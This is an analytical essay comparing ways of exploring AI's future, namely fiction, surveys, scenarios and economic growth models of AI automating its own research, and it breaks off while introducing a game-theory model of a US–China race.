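# Methods for exploring AI futures: fiction, single-discipline studies, multidisciplinary scenarios and interactive exercises compared

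## What does it mean to explore AI's future, and which methods are used?

Exploring the future of artificial intelligence (AI) means working out, in an organised way, how the technology may develop and how it may affect the societies that adopt it. Novelists, economists, pollsters, defence planners and game designers all do this. The wider field of futures studies is decades older than the current interest in AI. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide for people who build or use scenarios, quotes a description of the field as a "very fuzzy multi-field" and reviews nine competing ways of dividing it up.

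Several of the nine sources distinguish between studies that look for probable, possible and preferable futures. *Scenario types and techniques* turns these three aims into questions a user might ask: what will happen, what can happen, and how can a given target be reached?

A forecast answers the question "what will happen?" by stating how likely an event is, or when to expect it, precisely enough to be scored later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a survey that opened in April 2026, including some about the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. At the time, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the best system at 1.5 hours for 80% success on software tasks. The median expert expected 3.4 hours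 by the end of the year, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate predictions) 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours.

A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go. Its writer considers it plausible but may well think it unlikely. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors (April 2025), follows a single path from the systems of 2025 through rapid gains in capability to machines that do AI research themselves. A vision describes a future that somebody wants. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argue for a postcapitalist world without work, in which labour is automated.

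People constantly confuse scenarios with forecasts, sometimes deliberately. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two early writers of scenarios, would not have used the word for anything predictive, yet many practitioners now use it for forecasts with a few assumptions varied. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo report that scenario writers often shun forecasting, and that those who study probable and possible futures are often at odds with those who study desirable ones. The distinction is still useful for judging whether someone was wrong. If the best time horizon at the end of 2026 turns out to be 40 hours, the forecasters were wrong. But if 2027 passes without automated AI research, a writer whose scenario included it may not have been wrong, provided that she never called the scenario likely.

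### Avin's nine tools

Different methods can serve the same aim. A forecast, for example, can come from a poll, an equation or a hunch. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) is the closest thing to a catalogue of methods for AI. In it, Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes how common each of nine tools is, what it requires, and its strengths and weaknesses. The text first appeared in January 2019, so its remarks on what was scarce describe the situation then. The table summarises his judgements, with the tools sorted into five groups.

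| Group | Tool | Supply when Avin wrote | Good at | Bad at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Fictional narratives | Too many | Free imagination; fairly open to newcomers | Realism; pull to extremes; little accountability or diversity |
| Single-discipline studies | Books, models and arguments from one field | Growing fast, some fields absent | Depth of fact and argument | Prediction; joining up with other fields; expert disputes can paralyse readers |
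| Trends and surveys | Extrapolating data trends | Few centres, scattered data | Measurements that few people contest | Sudden jumps, feedback, non-linear change |
| Trends and surveys | Surveys of experts and the public | Few key studies | A snapshot of current beliefs; pooling cancels some biases | Prediction; questions are hard to write and easy to misread |
| Multidisciplinary scenarios | Interdisciplinary studies | Few, growing fast | A whole view of a complex topic; contact with policymakers | Groupthink, caution, choosing the right scope |
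| Multidisciplinary scenarios | Evidence synthesis | Few | A broad picture with policy in mind | Slow and laborious; evidence dates quickly |
| Interactive methods | Participatory workshops | None on long-term AI | Expert knowledge plus public legitimacy | Winning people's time; tutoring non-experts |
| Interactive methods | Interactive fiction, mainly video games | Several, few of them realistic | The player can try alternatives | The faults of fiction, plus the limits of a game budget |
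| Interactive methods | Role-play scenarios | Few | Stakeholders explore a future together | Gaps in the players' knowledge; dependence on a skilled facilitator |

Surveys fit more naturally with trend lines, since both usually produce a date or a number, although Avin counted surveys among the group methods.

These categories overlap. *AI 2027* is a scenario written as a story, and it came with a separate forecast of timelines. A Delphi study combines features of a survey and an expert group. The organisers question experts anonymously over several rounds and show them the group's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 people, including AI researchers, technologists, policy advisers and governance specialists. Avin notes that a scenario from any of these sources can also become the template for a role-play game.

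He mainly concludes that no tool is strictly better than all the others. Methods based on evidence and deep analysis can address only a limited range of questions and exclude most people, while methods that bring in many perspectives either lose detail or take a lot of time and facilitation. He therefore wants a balanced portfolio of methods. He also wants critics to look at the whole stock of stories about AI and ask which ones dominate people's imagination without deserving to. The biologist Drew Endy uses the phrase "half pipe of doom" for the danger that all attention goes to the utopian and dystopian extremes and nobody explores the possibilities in between.

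This is Avin's informed judgement. He cites no trials comparing the nine tools, and he admits that his examples lean towards the regions, languages and disciplines he knows best.

Avin knew of no participatory workshops on long-term AI, only on nearer-term topics such as self-driving cars, and he saw an unmet need for role-play games about AI that were both realistic and engaging. Such workshops and games now exist in some form. Merry Coleman, who wrote *What does the future look like for AI?*, attended workshops on Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence in Hawai'i in March 2019, and Avin's survey led directly to Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about AI futures.

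### Why AI is a hard case

Few forecasts about advanced AI can be checked yet. Nobody can score a prediction of human-level AI until it arrives, which will happen only once. Forecasters can build up a record on short, well-specified questions, such as whether a system will reach a certain test score by a certain date, but that record may not carry over to large, vague ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting dilemma in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, the American policy research organisation: AI researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting, superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but don't know the technology as well, and no data show whose opinion deserves more weight. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers directed and checked it.

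AI has no close historical precedent either. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The first figure concerns productivity and the second only use, so they do not strictly conflict, but forecasts based on one will differ greatly from forecasts based on the other.

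People who make predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also define it differently. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. On their test, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%.

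Surveys often use a different term, high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, part of a series that began in 2016, defined it as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for a lower standard, machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The RAND review uses both definitions, one in its summary and the other in its chapter on terms.

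The wording of a survey question can change the forecast by half a century. In the latest AI Impacts survey, whose results the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098. By a literal reading, machines that do every task better could also do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend as a considered view. The survey team is unsure why the gap is so large but suspects that definitions and phrasing account for part of it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists, defined as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The poll is small, but a different sample would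 probably still show disagreement about whether AGI has arrived.

Some of these disputes disappear once forecasters state what they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could therefore both be right. Definitions also affect policy advice. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the warning time they thought they had.

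The speed of AI development makes all this worse. Four leading AI companies released major models within 25 days at the end of 2025, while the RAND team was still writing. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much quicker survey, but METR still added a preview of Anthropic's new model, Mythos, to the measurements before the survey period ended.

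### Yardsticks for a comparison

Because few forecasts about AI can be scored yet, accuracy cannot be the only standard for judging a method. It matters most for forecasts that have come due and barely applies to a novel or a vision. The range of futures a method covers also matters, because decision-makers suffer most from the future that nobody mentioned. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) uses this range to distinguish prediction from foresight. Prediction looks for the likely outcome, while foresight is the organised study of several futures, including unexpected and desirable ones, to inform present decisions.

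A third criterion is consistency across domains, because a wide range of futures is of little use if those futures are internally inconsistent. For example, an imagined economy in which machines do most of the work needs a tax system, an electricity supply and a government that could plausibly coexist with it. *Scenario types and techniques* treats consistency checking as a separate step in building scenarios, after generating ideas and integrating them into a whole. This criterion favours methods that involve more than one discipline.

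Who takes part affects both the quality of the result and its legitimacy. Pérez-Ortiz wants marginalised groups involved, arguing that a broader set of perspectives reduces bias, and she wants the process open to public scrutiny. Usefulness to decision-makers is a separate matter. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows almost nothing about whether a given policy would change that chance. Defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are, and the review recommends treating AI forecasts the same way.

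Finally, people outside the field tend to underestimate how much effort these methods take. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses to get 1,580 usable responses, according to Portfolio. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* invited 826 experts through its two trackable recruitment channels, and 163 of them finished. A workshop needs fewer people but takes far more of each person's time.

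A method that does better on one of these measures often does worse on another. For example, prediction platforms must tie a question about AGI to concrete, checkable criteria so that they can score it, but those criteria describe something narrower than what most people mean by AGI.

### One question for every method

Methods are easier to compare when they address the same question, such as what would happen if AI systems took over most AI research. Novelists have long written about machines that improve themselves. Tom Davidson built a mathematical model of the process in 2023, and the scenario *AI 2027* depends on it. Players in role-play games can act as the companies and governments that would have to respond. The survey *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers disagree about whether such self-improvement is possible, when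 it might happen and how dangerous it would be.

The "intelligence explosion" in that title is an old idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which develop better ones still, each round faster than the last. Automating research work need not speed up progress, since progress may be getting harder, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. They still call how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

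The question also spans several disciplines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that includes computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek, and staff of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. An engineer can study how fast capabilities would grow, but the consequences depend just as much on how fast those capabilities spread. If AI advanced quickly inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy adopted it slowly, outsiders might see very little of the progress until a company released something.

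## What can fiction show about AI's future, and where does it mislead?

To explore a technology through fiction, a writer supposes that it exists, gives it to particular people in a particular place, and works out what they do next. The critic Darko Suvin called the supposed novelty a "novum". Its first effects are usually easy to guess. The later ones depend on the characters' employers, grudges and relatives, most of which an economic model leaves out. *Science fiction for hire?* (Marshall, Jennings and Anderton, 2023) describes a short story about a device that can recreate a dish from someone's memory of its taste. A father who is losing his memory uses it to take revenge on his adult children for a childhood prank, a use that a market study would be unlikely to list.

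A storyteller has to be specific. A policy paper can predict that AI will transform medicine, but a novelist has to decide who is in the room when the diagnosis arrives and whether anybody believes it. Fiction can mislead because the novelist also picks the change, the people and the outcome, and readers will accept a weak causal link if it makes a good scene.

### Asimov's computers design their successors

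Isaac Asimov's short story "The Last Question" (1956) is an early depiction of what would follow if machines took over AI research. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* summarises the plot as a supercomputer outliving humanity while it tries to answer an ultimate question about the universe. The question is whether anyone can reverse entropy, the running down of the universe's usable energy. In 2061 two drunk technicians ask Multivac, a giant computer that already adjusts and corrects itself because people can't do so quickly enough. It replies that it has too little data, and later computers give later generations the same reply. Eventually each computer designs and builds its own successor, which takes a million years or more, and passes on everything it has learned. The last one finds the answer after the stars and the human race have gone, and starts a new universe.

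Asimov does follow some consequences beyond the first step. One of the computers works out how to prevent old age and death, and a forecast of what the machines could do might have ended there. In the story, the population then doubles every ten years, people fill one galaxy after another, and their demand for energy grows even faster than the population.

But he leaves out nearly everything a government would want to know. Each generation of his machines takes so long to produce the next that nobody has to react quickly, whereas people would have to in Good's intelligence explosion. There is only one line of computers, so no company or country races another. Each computer keeps its predecessor's purpose, and nobody checks that it does. Nobody asks who owns the machines or what happened to the people who used to design them. The story also jumps from technicians who tend a computer to computers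 that no human understands, skipping the years in which AI systems do most of the research under human supervision. These omissions aren't faults in a short story about entropy, but they mean it can't help readers who want to understand those years.

### Stories written to order

Some organisations commission fiction to get that kind of detail. In science-fiction prototyping, which Brian David Johnson developed at the chipmaker Intel, engineers or writers produce short stories about a technology still in the laboratory, so that its designers can think about its effects on users before the product exists. Design fiction is a related practice that often takes the form of an invented object, such as an advertisement for a product that doesn't exist. In *Higher Education Science Fictions*, Andrew Cox (2021) describes his eighteen design fictions about AI and robots in universities, some of them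 written as dialogues, soliloquies or marketing copy. He wanted to bring ethics and teaching into a literature dominated by computer scientists. He has used the pieces to start class discussions, though his evidence that they work is his own experience.

Peter W. Singer and August Cole coined the term "useful fiction" for stories that present research to readers who would not finish a report. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) imagines a war with China and includes notes linking its main extrapolations to real technical developments. The notes let a sceptical reader check the technologies, but they give much less support to the plot, because evidence that a drone could be built doesn't make the war more likely.

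Other projects pair a writer with a scientist or technologist. In *AI 2041* (2021), the novelist Chen Qiufan wrote the stories, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Apple, Google and Microsoft, added essays on the technology behind each one. The critic Gary Wolfe, who generally distrusts such pairings, found this one persuasive and noticed that Chen uncovered potential problems with technologies whose promise Lee described. For the anthology *All Tomorrow's Futures*, the AI researcher Elizabeth Black helped five writers develop their stories in workshops and then wrote a response to the stories, according to King's College London's *King's academics look into crystal ball in new future gazing sci-fi anthology* (2024). In one story, an AI governs a future London where food and electricity are scarce and some ways of producing and eating food have become crimes.

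Marshall and colleagues describe in unusual detail how one research centre commissioned fiction about military AI. Trusted Autonomous Systems, an Australian defence research centre, had helped to develop a method for reducing the ethical risks of military AI and wanted stories to test it on. It hired Joanne Anderton, a science-fiction author with no background in defence.

1. The centre ordered three narratives of about 2,000 words, one each for air, land and sea, set five to ten years ahead. Each had to deal with responsibility for the AI, control over it, trust in it, the law, and records of what it had done.
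2. It gave Anderton notes on the technology she could use and the situations in which forces might deploy it. She could not make any real country or conflict recognisable.
3. Anderton took apart an earlier story from the Australian War College and found a simple plot in it: a set-up, an incident, a turn in which the characters react, and a resolution that shows the effect on them.
4. She made a template from this plot, filled it in for each case and sent her notes to the centre's stakeholders, who questioned whether the incidents were realistic and whether the characters behaved like military personnel.
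5. After several meetings and rewrites she turned the notes into prose, and the stakeholders asked for further changes over multiple drafts.

The process probably improved the military detail, but its effect on the portrayal of AI is less clear. The experts considered a system with a quirky personality that made suggestions in conversational English, a stock device of science fiction, unrealistic and ruled it out. By the time Anderton's account appeared in 2023, millions of people were conversing with ChatGPT. A military system need not talk like a chatbot, but the science fiction device may have been closer to how AI developed than the experts' advice was.

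The client also allowed characters to be tired, hesitant or prejudiced, but not to go rogue. This was an awkward restriction for an exercise meant to find the weak points in a safety method, since a soldier who ignores procedure is an obvious weak point. Anderton says she would have made the technology more problematic if she had been writing for herself. The same difficulty arises whenever the buyer of a story has an interest in its conclusion. Outsiders cannot always check for this bias. For example, France's Defence Innovation Agency employed a team of science-fiction writers to imagine future threats, and their work is classified.

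### Avin's four pressures

Most fiction about AI is written for the market rather than for such a client. Avin gives four reasons why this makes it a doubtful guide to the future: the need to entertain, the pressure to give AI a body, a lack of diversity, and limited accountability. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Authors' income depends on how many people like their work. Avin sees no reason why what entertains an audience should also inform it, and good reason to expect a pull towards extremes, particularly in expensive films. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, a survey of 300 works, fits this expectation. It identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear: people hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity; they hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant; they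 hope machines will gratify their desires but fear that humans will then no longer need one another; and they hope for power over others but fear that the AI will turn on them.

All eight hopes and fears are dramatic. The need to entertain cannot fully explain this, because the 300 works include non-fiction, whose authors face different incentives. Cave and Dihal also set out to classify hopes and fears, so a future in which AI is mildly useful would have had no obvious place in their scheme. A better test of the entertainment explanation would compare big-budget films with cheap novels from the same years. For the question about AI research, the list matters mostly because none of its eight headings concerns how quickly machines improve or who improves them, although obsolescence comes closest.

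The second pressure is that audiences need something to look at. A robot is easier to film than an algorithm, and Avin worries that robots draw attention away from computer networks, swarms and other forms of intelligence without an obvious body. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* associated AI stories with humanoid machines. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, and one called the robot servant or killer a "very common and very problematic narrative". But an AI character can be memorable without a humanoid body. The experts' second most frequent example was HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

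Interviews of this kind record which stories experts remember, and a count of the stories themselves would be better evidence. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) analysed 115 fictional AI systems with the help of critics and writers, but they chose the systems partly for their diversity, so the sample can't show how common robots are. Avin's worry is still reasonable, because AI systems that took over AI research would be software in a data centre, which is hard to show on film.

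The figures on diversity are much firmer. Avin accepts that science fiction as a whole has given marginalised writers a voice, but complains that a few popular works get most of the attention. Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) examined those popular works in *Who Makes AI?*, which covers 142 influential AI films from across a century. They found AI researchers in 86 of the films. Of the 116 AI professionals on screen, nine (8%) were women, including one emoji, compared with 22% in real life. No woman was the sole director of any of the 142 films.

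These numbers cover gender in popular cinema, so we can learn little from them about novels, or about class, race or nationality. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Beth Singler claims that most AI narratives are "written for and by young, white men". This may well be true, but she gives no count. The film data also suggest a distortion unrelated to gender, since the 86 films show only 116 researchers, or about 1.3 per film. Films have small casts, but an audience that has mostly seen a lone inventor in a laboratory will be poorly prepared for a company with thousands of staff that gradually hands over its research to AI.

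Accountability is the pressure with the least direct evidence. Avin observes that the buyers and critics who judge a novel are not mainly concerned with whether it prepared anyone for the future. The British magazine Big Issue retells an example from Asimov, who wrote a story in which no climber would ever conquer Everest. It was published seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit. The mistake did not end his career, and he cheerfully denied having any gift for prophecy. Avin doubts that misleading stories do great harm, since experts who try to give better guidance also tend to predict badly.

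### How often were the writers right?

A few people have checked how science-fiction writers' predictions turned out. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored those of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, says he commissioned the work because critics of long-range thinking about AI often assume that past futurists did badly. He was then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so a respectable record would help his case.

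Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. It searched these for predictions, partly by pattern-matching and partly by hand, and dropped those unrelated to technology. With help from contractors, it marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous. It also rated each one's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to support it. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally used the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

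The table gives Karnofsky's counts for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. His hit rates exclude ambiguous cases. The column that treats those cases as wrong is calculated from his figures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, ambiguous left out | Hit rate, ambiguous counted as wrong | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
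| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Some of the predictions were impressively accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screen of a telephone to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), Gavin Leech judged the three writers' record not great but not terrible. Karnofsky broadly agrees, except about Heinlein, whom he finds unserious.

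How much this proves depends first on how the writers and their predictions were selected. Karnofsky chose the three writers because they were famous for entertaining fiction, which avoids the usual mistake of picking people who are famous for having been right. But Arb did not collect two thirds of their non-fiction, and the predictions in it could be better or worse than those in the third it did collect.

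Vagueness is the more serious problem. The software engineer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that the best of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, was right 10% of the time. Ray Kurzweil scored 7% on a set of predictions that an admirer had claimed were 86% correct. Luu argues that futurists gain good reputations by making vague claims, counting only their successes and relying on generous graders. Arb counted failures too, but vague claims and generous grading remain a partial problem for its results. For example, Clarke predicted in 1964 that a person might one day conduct business from Tahiti as well as from London, and Karnofsky accepts this as correct by assuming that Clarke meant a business call. Luu did not grade the Big Three, so his low percentages do not contradict Arb's.

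The ratings also depend partly on the grader's judgment. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer (2025) had a language model find and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. It matched ten of them to Arb's list and gave seven the same score as Arb, even after Spicer had adjusted his instructions because the model tended to grade more harshly. The difficulty ratings seem unreliable too. Asimov and Clarke did better on the predictions rated difficult than on the whole set, when one would expect them to do worse. The numbers are small, but the graders also had to guess, decades later, which predictions had seemed obvious when they were made.

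There is also no agreed standard for a good score. The nearest comparison is *The Year 2000*, by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A 2002 paper judged its forecasts about 45% accurate. Asimov and Clarke, who made predictions as a sideline, did about as well, but nobody has shown that the two sets of predictions were equally hard.

The most important limit here is that Arb took no predictions from fiction. It measured how well three imaginative and scientifically literate men predicted the future in essays and interviews. This is some evidence that people who invent futures for a living have some ability to anticipate real ones, but hardly any evidence about stories.

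### Judging fiction by the possibilities it raises

Many critics would say that accuracy is the wrong test for fiction. The scholars whom Marshall and colleagues review treat science fiction as a way to explore and challenge the present, and few science fiction writers set out to predict anything. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) offers a more practical defence, arguing that once a scenario becomes a story, the public can reason about whether it is plausible. Readers can then dismiss an unfounded fear, or consider one that had sounded too far-fetched to discuss. The article concedes that apocalyptic stories may also undermine confidence in useful AI.

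This defence is right about what fiction is for, but it would justify almost any story, since almost any story raises some possibility. A fairer test is whether a writer raised one that specialists had not yet worked out, in enough detail for others to argue with. Asimov passes this test, since he described computers that design better computers nine years before Good published his account of an intelligence explosion. He also explained that computers took over the work because people had become too slow to do it. But he had no evidence about the pace of the process, and his story gives no reason to expect a new generation every million years rather than every month.

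## What can one discipline work out by itself?

The main advantage of studying AI's future within a single discipline is that a reader who doubts a conclusion can look for the assumption behind it. Asimov could decide for himself how long each generation of machines took to design the next, but an economist has to derive the pace from stated assumptions, by rules that other economists accept. The disadvantage is that each discipline treats as fixed many things that the others study. Both are easy to see in economics, where respectable methods have produced estimates of AI's effect on growth that range from negligible to explosive.

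### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Under the theorem, if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by those tasks' share of GDP times the average saving on them. For example, if AI cut costs by 20% on tasks that make up 10% of GDP, productivity would rise by 2%.

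In the draft that Acemoglu circulated in April 2024, the calculation ran as follows.

1. AI could affect about 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all tasks (0.199 × 0.23).
3. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks. This is the average from two studies, one of professional writing and one of customer support.
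4. Labour makes up about 57% of the tasks' total cost, so the overall saving is about 15.4% (0.27 × 0.57).
5. Productivity therefore rises by about 0.71% over ten years (0.046 × 0.154).

People easily misread the result as an annual figure. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog, notes that it comes to only 0.07% a year and that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible. Acemoglu then lowers his estimate to less than 0.55%, because many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success that an AI system could learn from. A later version of his paper gives 0.66% and 0.53%, which is why people cite different numbers.

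The arithmetic is correct, but some of the inputs are much weaker than others. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which may require a firm to pay for a system built for one purpose, whereas firms can subscribe to a general language model. If firms found it profitable to use AI for every task it could affect, the ten-year gain would be 3.1%. If AI also saved twice as much on each task, the gain would be 6.1%, or about 0.6% a year, which would matter a good deal to a finance ministry but is far from explosive growth.

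More generous inputs make so little difference because the method counts each saving only once. Suppose that research makes up 3% of the economy and AI halves its cost. By Acemoglu's rule, productivity rises by 1.5% and no further. But cheaper research should also lead to more research, and its results would raise productivity in the other 97% of the economy for years. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he dismisses such effects in a single sentence while claiming to cover AI's whole impact on the economy. The critic says productivity growth could double merely because more fields came to rely on research that uses a lot of computing power.

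### What happens when technology does the research

Other economists put research at the centre of their models. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2017 how automation by AI could make growth accelerate. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the central question as a contest between diminishing returns, which slow research down, and self-improvement, which speeds it up. A simple version of the model needs only one equation:

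dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and R is research effort. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders further discovery. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because, when the number of researchers doubles, some of them duplicate each other's work.

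If humans do all the research and their number stays the same, R is constant. With φ at 0.5, each doubling of technology then takes 41% longer than the last. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found roughly this pattern in 2020 across industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that research effort grows in proportion to the technology. We can then replace R with A:

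dA/dt = A^φ × A^λ = A^(φ+λ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is more than 1, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as technology improves. Growth is steady if the sum is 1 and slows down if it is less. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| φ | λ | Sum | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
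|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Same length | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 22 months | 13.9 years |

With λ at 0.7, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real technology can do this, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then. With λ at 0.4, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that diminishing returns or a bottleneck can prevent one.

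However, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that improvements can arrive faster even as each one takes more work than the last, provided that enough extra work happens in parallel and researchers share their results. People who argue that ideas are getting harder to find and people who expect AI progress to accelerate may therefore both be right.

### Where the estimates put us

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists at universities and METR, make the equation more realistic. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. They call an acceleration in progress self-sustaining if it happens without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. To test for this, they multiply three quantities and check whether the product exceeds 1.

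The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the simple equation it equals λ/(1−φ), which is 1.4 in the fast case above and 0.8 in the slow one. The economists estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining results from many tests into one score. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

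They know least about the last quantity, how much each extra point adds to research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be and get about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is enough to make the next doubling of efficiency as fast as the last.

For comparison, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the measured benefits were not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

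This conclusion depends on figures that could easily be wrong. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, but the economists also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold gain each year. If we change only that figure, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to between 7% and 8% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough. Research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would push the threshold back up. The fourfold gain is also very likely an overestimate. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4.4% per point, which fails both tests.

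Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This seems right to me only in the limited sense that replacing one or two inputs with others from the same literature reverses the answer, which any reader can check.

Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for their own research, but some have since appeared. A 2026 blog post by the software developer Simon Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, or roughly $150,000 over a working year. But a company can spend far more on agents without getting a proportional increase in useful research.

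Even an acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost nearly halves, and then progress stalls until something improves the other process. Experiments may be such a bottleneck. OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and nearly all the rest for experiments. If experiments need scarce chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

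Money could loosen that constraint. In the 2025 GATE model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out both this loop and the one that runs through research. The gap between his result and explosive growth therefore comes mostly from what each model includes, and much less from disagreement about today's AI systems.

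Both could be right for a while. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could become much better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, and improve only slowly at messier work. AI research would then accelerate while the productivity statistics stayed close to Acemoglu's forecast.

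### Root's race between two countries

Growth models leave out rivals, the main concern of game theory. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, first models a race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. The two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotage, whatever the other does. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its policy alone.

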